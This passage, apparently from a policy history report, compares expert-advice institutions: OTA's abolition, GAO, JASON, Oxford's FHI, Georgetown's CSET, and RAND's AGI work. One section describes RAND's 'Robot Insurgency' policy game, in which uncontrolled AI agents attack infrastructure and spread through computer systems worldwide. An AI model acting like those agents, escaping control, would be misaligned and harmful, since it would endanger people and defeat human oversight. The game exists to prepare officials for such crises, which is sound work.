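OTA's critics had a reasonable argument that it was too slow. Robert Walker, who became chairman of the House science committee in 1995, later said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Packard's argument about duplication was weaker, because the auditors mostly reviewed existing programmes, the research service answered short questions, and neither had OTA's technical staff. The Senate's spending committee opposed moving OTA's functions to the research service because it thought the merger would damage the service.

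Distrust of OTA had built up over years. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong about missile defence. Its board was evenly split between the parties, but that could not remove the suspicion. Committee chairs requested the studies, and Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's creation until January 1995, so even a scrupulously neutral report could seem partisan because one party had chosen the question.

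OTA also had few defenders. Apart from the twelve members on its board and the few dozen who chaired committees, most members of Congress had little direct reason to care about it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had survived by staying neutral between the parties, which also left neither party with a strong reason to fight for it. Of the explanations for the closure, this one best accounts for why Congress abolished OTA but only cut back the auditors, who served far more members.

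### The auditors take over

Congress turned first to the National Academies and universities, and from 2002 to its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, on using fingerprints and other physical traits to identify people at the border. It had published 16 assessments by April 2020, fewer than one a year, compared with OTA's 15 to 20 a year. The comparison is a little unfair to GAO, which also put technical experts on its ordinary audits.

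In 2019 GAO created a separate science and technology team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. The team is harder to abolish than OTA was because it is part of a large agency with many other duties. But GAO usually checks whether the government has spent money properly, and auditors are trained to look for evidence of what has already happened rather than to estimate what a technology might do in ten years.

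### JASON's part-time model

JASON began in 1960, when a group of young physicists wanted to keep doing defence work after the generation that had built the atomic bomb, without leaving their universities. Townes, who later reviewed Carter's paper, helped them find a home at a nonprofit that advised the Pentagon. The group is named after the hero of Greek myth. Gizmodo reported that it had roughly 50 members in 2019. By then it had expanded from physics into subjects such as artificial intelligence, health and climate.

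JASON's existing members choose new ones, so no sponsor can appoint a friendly expert. Members hold security clearances. Agencies propose questions, and the group decides which it can usefully answer. For about six weeks each summer, usually in La Jolla, California, small teams hear briefings, do their own calculations and write reports. MITRE, a nonprofit company, now manages the contracts and pays members by the day. Their main salaries come from their universities, so a member who annoys the Pentagon risks only some summer income.

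### The electronic barrier in Vietnam

JASON's best-known study shows the strengths and limits of its model. In the summer of 1966, McNamara asked JASON and a group of scientists from Harvard and MIT to examine the war in Vietnam. They concluded that bombing North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on its ability to support the fighting in the South. At the time, RAND's Leon Gouré was telling officials that air attacks in the South were working.

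As an alternative, the scientists proposed a barrier of microphones and small mines, which aircraft would drop along the supply routes through Laos and near the border between North and South Vietnam. Some of the mines would do little more than make a noise when someone stepped on them. Patrol aircraft would pick up the signals and call in bombers. The scientists estimated that the barrier would cost about $800 million a year and warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with it, perhaps quickly.

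McNamara ordered the barrier built. The part across Laos operated until 1973. The Air Force claimed that it helped destroy thousands of trucks a season, but intelligence agencies heavily discounted those claims, and supplies kept reaching the South. Many of the scientists had hoped the barrier would replace the bombing of the North, but the government built it and kept bombing. By then the scientists were back at their universities and had little say in how the military used their idea.

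The Pentagon Papers revealed the study in 1971, and protesters picketed members' homes and disrupted their lectures. Secrecy had allowed the scientists to advise McNamara bluntly, but it also meant the public learned about their weapons before it heard their doubts about the bombing.

### The crises of 2002 and 2019

A dispute over JASON's right to choose its own members caused its first serious funding crisis. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and then JASON's main sponsor, asked the group to accept three members it had picked. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its support. Within months the Pentagon office that oversaw DARPA took over the contract. The group was still mostly physicists, so DARPA had some reason to want different expertise, but a sponsor that appoints members can appoint people who agree with it.

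The second crisis became public on 9 April 2019, when Representative Jim Cooper asked at a hearing whether the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, called the decision a startling blow to independent science advice. Gizmodo reported instead that MITRE had let the contract expire on 31 March. Both accounts could be true if MITRE's contract ran out because the Pentagon would not renew it. Defense News (2019) reported that the Pentagon confirmed it was ending the agreement but did not rule out using JASON again.

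The gap threatened studies that several other agencies had already requested, because all those agencies relied on the same contract. The International Business Times quoted JASON's vice chair, Ellen Williams, warning of "a very real chance" that the group would in effect disband. By the end of April the NNSA had stepped in. In June it awarded MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Meanwhile, 28 members of Congress had written to ask the Pentagon why it had dropped the group.

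One of the three studies was about how plutonium ages, a subject JASON had already reviewed in 2006. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and the government had been planning a large new factory to replace the plutonium cores of old warheads. Weapons laboratories had tested the danger by mixing in a faster-decaying form of plutonium, which made samples age about 16 times as fast, so 60 years of ageing took less than four. In its 2006 review, JASON found that the plutonium in most types of warhead should last at least 100 years, which disappointed some officials and weakened the case for a big factory. In November 2019 it gave the NNSA more welcome advice, urging the government to restart production soon as insurance, but criticised the agency for neglecting research on ageing.

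Congress told the Pentagon in December 2019 to seek JASON's advice again, and the group has continued to work for other agencies. It reported to the National Science Foundation in 2024 on protecting research from foreign interference. Sponsors seldom announce their contracts with JASON, so outsiders cannot easily tell how secure its funding is.

### Part-time experts and full-time staff

JASON can attract people who would not leave a professorship for a government office or a think tank, but it gets little of their time. Fifty members working for six weeks provide 300 weeks of work, about what six full-time analysts do in a year. That is enough to check whether a laser could work or a calculation is sound. Wohlstetter's basing study took about three years, including months of briefings to persuade the Air Force, and a summer group probably could not have done it.

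Part-time advice is not especially cheap either. The NNSA's contract cost about $1.7 million per study, compared with a little over $1 million in 2019 prices for a full OTA assessment in 1984. The NNSA was also paying to keep the group together, so an extra study would probably have cost less than that average.

OTA had permanent staff, so Peter Sharfman's team could work on all three missile defence publications between 1984 and 1988 and correct earlier judgments as the programme changed. OTA's panels also brought in critics before publication, which JASON's secret studies rarely do. But OTA's staff depended on Congress for their jobs, and the office closed within months when Congress withdrew its budget. JASON's members still had university jobs in 2019, so a few months' funding was enough to save the group.

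### Attempts to revive OTA

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law left the money out. In a review the same year, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the research service and adding a small office under a science adviser. The Academy did not evaluate reopening OTA, because it thought Congress had already made GAO responsible for technology assessment.

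The latest attempt began on 29 October 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026).

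The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness and might give ordinary members more reason to value the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) also treats members' demand as the main obstacle to a lasting revival. But the quality of a quick answer depends on what the staff already know. OTA's full reports took one to two years, so a scientist on a one-year visit might leave before finishing one. The new office would therefore still need a permanent core of staff.

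Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this bill was introduced only about two months before the end of the current one. It specifies no funding. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, less than a fifth of what OTA received in 1995 after adjusting for inflation.

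## Two university centres on AI strategy: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Georgetown's CSET

Two later university centres studied how AI might affect security and politics, using mostly private money rather than the federal funding that supported OTA and JASON. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford ran from 2005 to 2024 and studied mainly dangers that might be decades away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington opened in 2019 and works mainly on decisions that officials face now.

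### FHI's money and staff

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI with a grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had given Oxford more than £70 million. The grant covered three years and paid for a handful of people. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers, wrote the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). It states that FHI aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

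In its first decade, FHI often had to take whatever work it could get funded. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human abilities. The insurer Amlin later paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers that relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60 per cent of FHI's money came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

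AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about *existential risks*, events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI then received larger gifts from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna: £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

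Bostrom protected FHI's researchers from most of the usual duties of academic life. They did not have to teach, held very few planning meetings and could start their own research groups. But most contracts gave them only two or three years to work on questions about the next century, and FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired. Sandberg argues that the short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, since Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

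### FHI's ideas about AI

FHI tried to build general strategic concepts through what it called *macrostrategy*, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. One of the clearest products of this work was "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper on AI races by Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI, and the winner gains 100. If both test their systems carefully, each has an even chance of winning. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them is sure to win, but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. The table shows one company's expected gain.

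| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Company tests** | 50 | 0 |
| **Company skips tests** | 80 | 40 |

Skipping the tests pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies skip them, and each expects 40 instead of the 50 it would get if both tested. Now suppose that a disaster would also cost each company 200. Skipping alone is then worth 80 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is less than 50, so a company that trusts its rival to test will also test. If it expects the rival to skip, it will skip too, because testing is worth −40 and skipping is worth 0. Fear of the other can therefore produce a race that neither company wants, much as in Schelling's model of surprise attack.

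The paper's own model had several teams of differing skill. In it, extra teams and greater hostility between them could raise the danger. More surprisingly, so could better information about everyone's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. Like Schelling's table, the model is weak because nobody knows the real probabilities. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), a proposal for a new AI strategy institute, Wallsten complains that models of AI competition still lack empirical support.

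Another FHI idea, the *unilateralist's curse*, applies when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing dangerous information. Suppose the action is harmful, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If ten people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. FHI's researchers concluded that such people should defer to the group's judgment or, better, set up institutions to coordinate their decisions.

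FHI also worked on more immediate problems. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to start a programme on the governance of AI and published a research agenda for the field the next year. His group's members and collaborators surveyed AI researchers on when machines might match people, studied China's AI industry and helped write an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. They also drew lessons from the failed Baruch Plan. The group became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it moved to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions.

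Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told the journalist Tom Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) also quotes Seth Baum, who works at another think tank on catastrophic risks. Baum thought FHI's picture of one AI system taking over the world was outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many separate systems. But FHI had itself published that objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which its researcher Eric Drexler argued that a collection of specialised AI services could do most of what people wanted from a single powerful agent.

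### How FHI closed

FHI and the University of Oxford had irritated each other for years. FHI's administrators jokingly defined a unit called "the Oxford" as 308 emails, the number it took to obtain one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. The university had complaints too, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024). FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the official email system, travelled without risk assessments and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the philosophy faculty that housed FHI paying the bill. FHI had also outgrown the faculty, and most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, said the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

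In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, so it never spent a large part of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its researchers, Jan Kulveit, had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but Oxford's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

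Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021, a few months after the move to new offices. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

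Two scandals followed. Some FHI staff had visited the Bahamas while Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was planning large donations for work on the long-term future. His business collapsed in late 2022, and it emerged that he had defrauded his customers. Then in January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, at 23, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. Bostrom called the email disgusting and apologised, but added that possible genetic causes of group differences were outside his expertise. Some of his staff thought the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned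 to work.

Senior staff had meanwhile considered hiring a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, and moving FHI to one of Oxford's colleges, to the physics faculty or out of the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because the staff valued the Oxford name. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who came to take back his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

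404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes FHI's closing statement, which blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford replied to Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, saying that it regularly considered how best to organise its research, had decided to close FHI as a result, and recognised the institute's "important contribution". Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

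The scandals alone cannot explain why Oxford closed FHI, because the freeze came about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and the publication of the email. They may still have made FHI harder to rescue. Oxford's explanation about capacity is plausible but incomplete, because within four months it announced a new lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI in the same faculty. Capacity also cannot explain why FHI had to stop raising money that might have paid for more administrators, unless the university's rules prevented that use of the money.

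Most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side, and the head of the faculty declined to be interviewed. Even so, Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how others at Oxford would hear its messages and reorganised itself poorly as it grew. Records from 2020 held by the faculty would show whether the faculty was reacting to specific management failures or wanted a different kind of institute.

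Dafoe's group, a rough comparison, worked on related subjects under the same faculty until 2021 and survived after leaving. That suggests the faculty was a large part of the problem, but the group also left Bostrom's management, so its survival is not enough to tell the two causes apart. Ough pointed out in 2024 that the more conventional Global Priorities Institute had survived in the same faculty, but that institute closed the following year, possibly for other reasons.

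### CSET's data, translators and former officials

CSET began with far more money than FHI. Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024), a repost of a 2019 news report, puts its founding grant from Open Philanthropy at $55 million. Jason Matheny, the founding director, was an FHI alumnus who had run the US intelligence agencies' advanced research programme. He thought there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply".

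CSET's founding staff combined expertise in AI with experience in the federal government. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before spending nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Dafoe's group. Lynne Weil, who handled external affairs, had worked in Congress for twelve years and in the executive branch for four, according to LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University have/had a hierarchical*, which copies the staff's early biographies. Dewey Murdick, the first head of data science and later CSET's second director, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security.

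CSET also built tools that a lone academic could hardly maintain. Its data team runs a public map of scientific research that groups related papers so users can see which fields are growing and where. Another tool traces the supply chain for advanced computer chips and shows which countries control each step. A translation manager oversees English versions of foreign documents, mostly Chinese, that American officials could not otherwise read. RAND's analysts got similar data from the Air Force, but CSET collects its data from public sources and publishes much of it.

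Most of CSET's reports are about current decisions. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its staff testified to Congress in 2025 on Chinese technology transfer and on trade secrets in AI, explained the significance of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and commented on the Trump administration's AI plan. Three of the analysts named in the report hold fellowships named after Andrew Marshall, though their work is usually more closely tied to upcoming votes in Congress than Marshall's was.

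### The study of Chinese military contracts

In September 2025 CSET published *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of who was selling AI to China's armed forces. CSET researchers collected thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and examined nearly 3,000 contract awards related to AI. The suppliers included newer companies as well as the traditional state-owned arms makers. The researchers concluded that "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes, was already a reality.

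The Wall Street Journal reported the study as an exclusive. In October CSET held a conference based partly on the findings, and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech. CSET says the study also informed Congress's oversight of advanced chip exports to China. The study is relevant to that oversight because American chips are harder to keep from the Chinese military if its suppliers include ordinary commercial companies.

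This account of success comes from CSET itself, and Moolenaar's committee already wanted tighter limits on chip sales. The study probably gave the committee better evidence for that position, much as Wohlstetter's figures may have helped officers who already favoured moving the B-47s. A new restriction on a company that CSET had identified first would be stronger evidence of influence. The contracts are also limited evidence about the Chinese military, because China is unlikely to publish its most secret purchases and an award shows that the military bought something but not whether it worked.

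### CSET in 2026

Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, when Murdick left, and still held that title in the annual report published in 2026. Cara LaPointe, the director of analysis, came from the US Department of the Navy, where she was director of strategic assessment, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. A six-member advisory board, which began in October 2025, includes Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

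The annual report does not give CSET's headcount or budget. It describes seven research teams and names about 25 staff, and the CSET staff page from July 2026 adds others who work on translation, software, finance and administration. CSET therefore probably has more than 30 staff.

CSET lists its donors by size of gift. In 2025 Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and three foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and two defence contractors gave smaller amounts, and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is not on the list.

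CSET has therefore found other donors, but it may still depend on its first one. The list covers only gifts made in 2025, so CSET may still be spending earlier grants. The listed gifts total at least $2.4 million. If 30 staff cost $200,000 each including overheads, CSET would need $6 million a year. The listed gifts could cover that only if some of the larger ones were well above the minimum for their size band. Otherwise, CSET is also using other money. In March 2026 Wallsten still described CSET's funding as extremely concentrated in a single philanthropic source.

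### Funders, hosts and freedom to choose questions

Wallsten uses FHI to warn about university hosts and CSET to warn about relying on a single funder. The case against university hosts is stronger. FHI had money it could not spend, so a second large donor would not have saved it. Relying on one funder has not yet obviously harmed CSET, though CSET could have been in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy had lost interest before other donors appeared.

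A single funder can also influence research by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy was very concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and Toner had worked there before helping to found CSET. But much of CSET's work concerns Chinese industry, computer chips and the American workforce, so it seems less likely to be merely repeating its funder's concerns. The newer donors raise a different problem, because CSET studies markets in which Google and NVIDIA have a large stake. Google.org's gift is large enough for this to matter, though NVIDIA's is probably too small.

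CSET also has a host university that could close it or restrict its hiring. Its position looks safer than FHI's because Georgetown's School of Foreign Service trains future officials and has good reason to value briefings to Congress, while Oxford's philosophers had less use for most of what FHI produced. Georgetown's interest in CSET's work could weaken if a future dean had other priorities or if that work caused the university political trouble.

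FHI's researchers had more freedom than CSET's to choose their subjects, especially after 2017, when unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy meant they no longer needed projects like Amlin's. They could spend years on a question no official had asked. CSET's teams have to keep up with Congress and the news, although their datasets take years to build and can remain useful after any one controversy has passed.

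FHI's freedom allowed its researchers to develop concepts that many AI researchers now use, and its work reached some governments. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted a book by FHI's Toby Ord at the United Nations in 2021. But FHI had no client like RAND's Air Force, which had forces to organise and a reason to turn ideas into procedures, so it is hard to find a decision that FHI's model of AI races changed. Some of its ideas may hardly have circulated outside the institute. When staff listed threats to FHI in 2019, one popular entry was that too much of their research was ending up in private documents.

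The Future of Humanity Institute's best-known book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, may also have had effects that he did not want. Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and soon afterwards he helped to found OpenAI. Ough suggests that the book's vivid account may have made people like Altman more alert to how powerful AI could become.

CSET has mostly not tried to build a general theory. The closest it came in 2025 was a closed workshop on what happens when AI systems automate AI research. The experts disagreed strongly, so CSET worked out where they unexpectedly agreed, where they really differed and what data might settle the question. That is a useful start on a strategic problem, but developing a concept comparable to second-strike capability would also require working out what rival governments should build or avoid.

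## RAND's own work on advanced AI, 2022–2026

RAND's analysts had worked out what a nuclear second strike required. After Jason Matheny became its president in July 2022, RAND turned to similar questions about advanced AI. Matheny had founded CSET and then worked on technology and security in the Biden White House. RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division now has two centres for this work. The Technology and Security Policy Center works on AI security. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies what governments should do if companies build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

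The AGI centre began as an initiative in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe a staff of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers, a mixture much like the one John Williams wanted in the late 1940s. They argue that if RAND wrongly assumed AGI was impossible, the United States would be "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. They do not forecast when that will be.

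### Gifts in place of an Air Force contract

Early RAND was funded by a contract with the military service that used its advice. The AGI centre is instead funded by gifts and by income from RAND's operations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

Open Philanthropy, the main early funder of CSET, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for Matheny to spend as he chose. He put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that October (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). It later gave $2.5 million for fellowships and research (*RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*) and $5 million for several initiatives. The security centre received $6 million (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging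 Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new centre on China, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a $10 million grant in September 2025.

These seven gifts come to $42 million. General Arnold's $10 million would be worth about $180 million today, so comparing the AI work with RAND's founding exaggerates the scale of the AI work. But Matheny could spend much of the new money at his discretion, which gave him some of the freedom that Arnold's money had given Collbohm.

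RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but donors can still influence which subjects it studies. A RAND president who receives money from people worried about catastrophic AI risks has good reason to study those risks. The larger difference from the 1950s may be that the donors do not command forces or write regulations. When the Air Force paid for a study, some officer usually needed the answer, whereas RAND's AI researchers have to find their own audience in government.

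### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training the most powerful models to report to the government on the training and the results of safety tests. In December the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon revealed that RAND had helped to draft the order. Best of AI's summary of the article, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, attributes the story to an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. It names Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist, among those involved, and says that the reporting rules matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) describes RAND as part of a growing network of influence backed by technology money.

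The researcher objected that RAND had proposed key provisions itself instead of helping officials write down their own priorities. Liberty Nation, a partisan site, quoted the researcher calling this an "influence operation". RAND's spokesman replied that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny with complaints that RAND's role had been "outsized" and that the order would protect established AI companies. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff contributed a good deal.

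RAND had always proposed policy to officials. Kaufmann briefed McNamara on sparing cities and then helped write the speech announcing the policy. The criticism has more force here because Open Philanthropy, a private donor with views on AI policy, was paying for much of RAND's AI work and gave $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order. Even so, the match between the order and the donor's priorities is weak evidence that the donor directed anything. Matheny had worked at FHI and held similar views long before these grants, so Open Philanthropy may have funded someone it already agreed with. RAND's dated drafts would show which provisions began there and whether the White House had already decided on them.

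The episode is also the clearest known case of RAND's recent AI work affecting government policy. The effect was brief, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### How a "Day After AGI" game works

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that presidents rarely get to choose their crises. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Biden's plan for stable relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause similar surprises and want officials to plan for them now.

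RAND's main tool for studying advanced AI is the *policy game*, in which people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. The "Day After AGI" games adapt a format that RAND used in the 1990s to study nuclear proliferation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the others usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

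The game has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the players on events, and the players discuss what is happening, consider options from their imaginary staffs and agree on advice for the president. The situation usually gets worse in the second turn. Note-takers record what the players wanted to know, which tools they wished they had, and which plans they thought someone should have written beforehand. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several groups.

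In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

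RAND ran this game four times, starting in the spring of 2025. The players' advice depended above all on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If they thought the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, which a government could hardly seek while mobilising against China.

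Players in the Robot Insurgency game could not be sure who was attacking them. The game is useful because it shows players how much their strategy had depended on identifying the attacker, which Brodie assumed in 1946 a victim could always do. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. They also wanted to set up a private channel to Beijing in advance, improve ways of tracing AI agents, and be able to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots, because the country might need some of those machines to recover.

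### Twenty-six economic games

By the autumn of 2025 RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. He puts the total at more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per two-hour game. The centre now says it has run hundreds of games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scenario about a biological crisis. Players wanted, among other things, better early warning of outbreaks and closer monitoring of who has dangerous AI.

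The largest published set of games concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and three colleagues, 2026) combines notes from 26 games that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. RAND published the report on 16 November 2026 and funded it from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers so fast that existing safety nets would fail. The researchers concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

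Running a game many times reduces the risk of mistaking chance agreement for a general pattern. If only half of all possible groups would ask for a channel to Beijing, four groups would still all ask for it one time in 16, so the unanimity of the four Robot Insurgency groups is only modest evidence about what other groups would want. Agreement among nearly all of 26 groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

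But repeating the games does not test the scenario the players were given. The economic games began with AI causing a severe disruption, so players who worried about lost jobs were partly restating the premise. The twenty-six games provide no evidence of how likely such a crisis is. Girven accepts this limit and describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

The choice of players matters too. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Fifteen of the analysts were junior, and junior analysts made up nine of the 12 players in one session. People who study AI professionally may take a rogue AI more seriously than a real cabinet would, and may also know better what to ask.

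RAND could learn more from its games by changing one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the cyberattack scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly. If RAND gave a random half of the groups that ability and they chose less aggressive measures than the others, that would be some evidence that investing in tracing would calm a real crisis. So far the games have mostly produced lists of what players wanted, and a list compiled in two hours cannot show which items are worth the money.

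### What people mean by AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first published game report, describes six games in which players heard that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. How much time players thought they had to respond depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to act more aggressively and to move faster by bypassing its usual procedures.

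Two players who disagreed may therefore have been imagining different machines. One might think of software that can do any office job, which companies would take years to adopt, leaving time for negotiation. Another might think of a system that quickly designs a better version of itself, which might not leave that time.

RAND has not settled on a precise meaning of AGI. Mitre and Predd describe it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, but an official could not use that description to determine when a company has achieved it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is contested. Some vagueness is sensible in a game about a confusing crisis, since a real president would face the same confusion. It does more harm in strategy papers, where readers need to know what the advice is for. By contrast, Wohlstetter's team knew what one bomb would do to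 a parked B-47, even though they did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have.

### The Rideout strategy

RAND's most obviously Cold War proposal also starts from the players' disagreement about the advantage of being first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous because each country believes the winner will gain overwhelming and lasting power. During the Cold War, a force that could "ride out" an attack could still launch a second strike. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to do something similar for AI by making its AI industry hard to cripple and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or slow it down.

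Schelling's model of surprise attack helps show why this might work. To use invented numbers, if peace is worth 1 to each side and destroying a rival's data centres is worth 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of an attack by mistake is enough to make both sides strike. If the rival has spare data centres and backups, so that the attack is worth only 0.4, both sides wait until that chance reaches 60 per cent. As with bombers, the less an attack would gain, the higher the risk of a mistaken attack must be before both sides strike.

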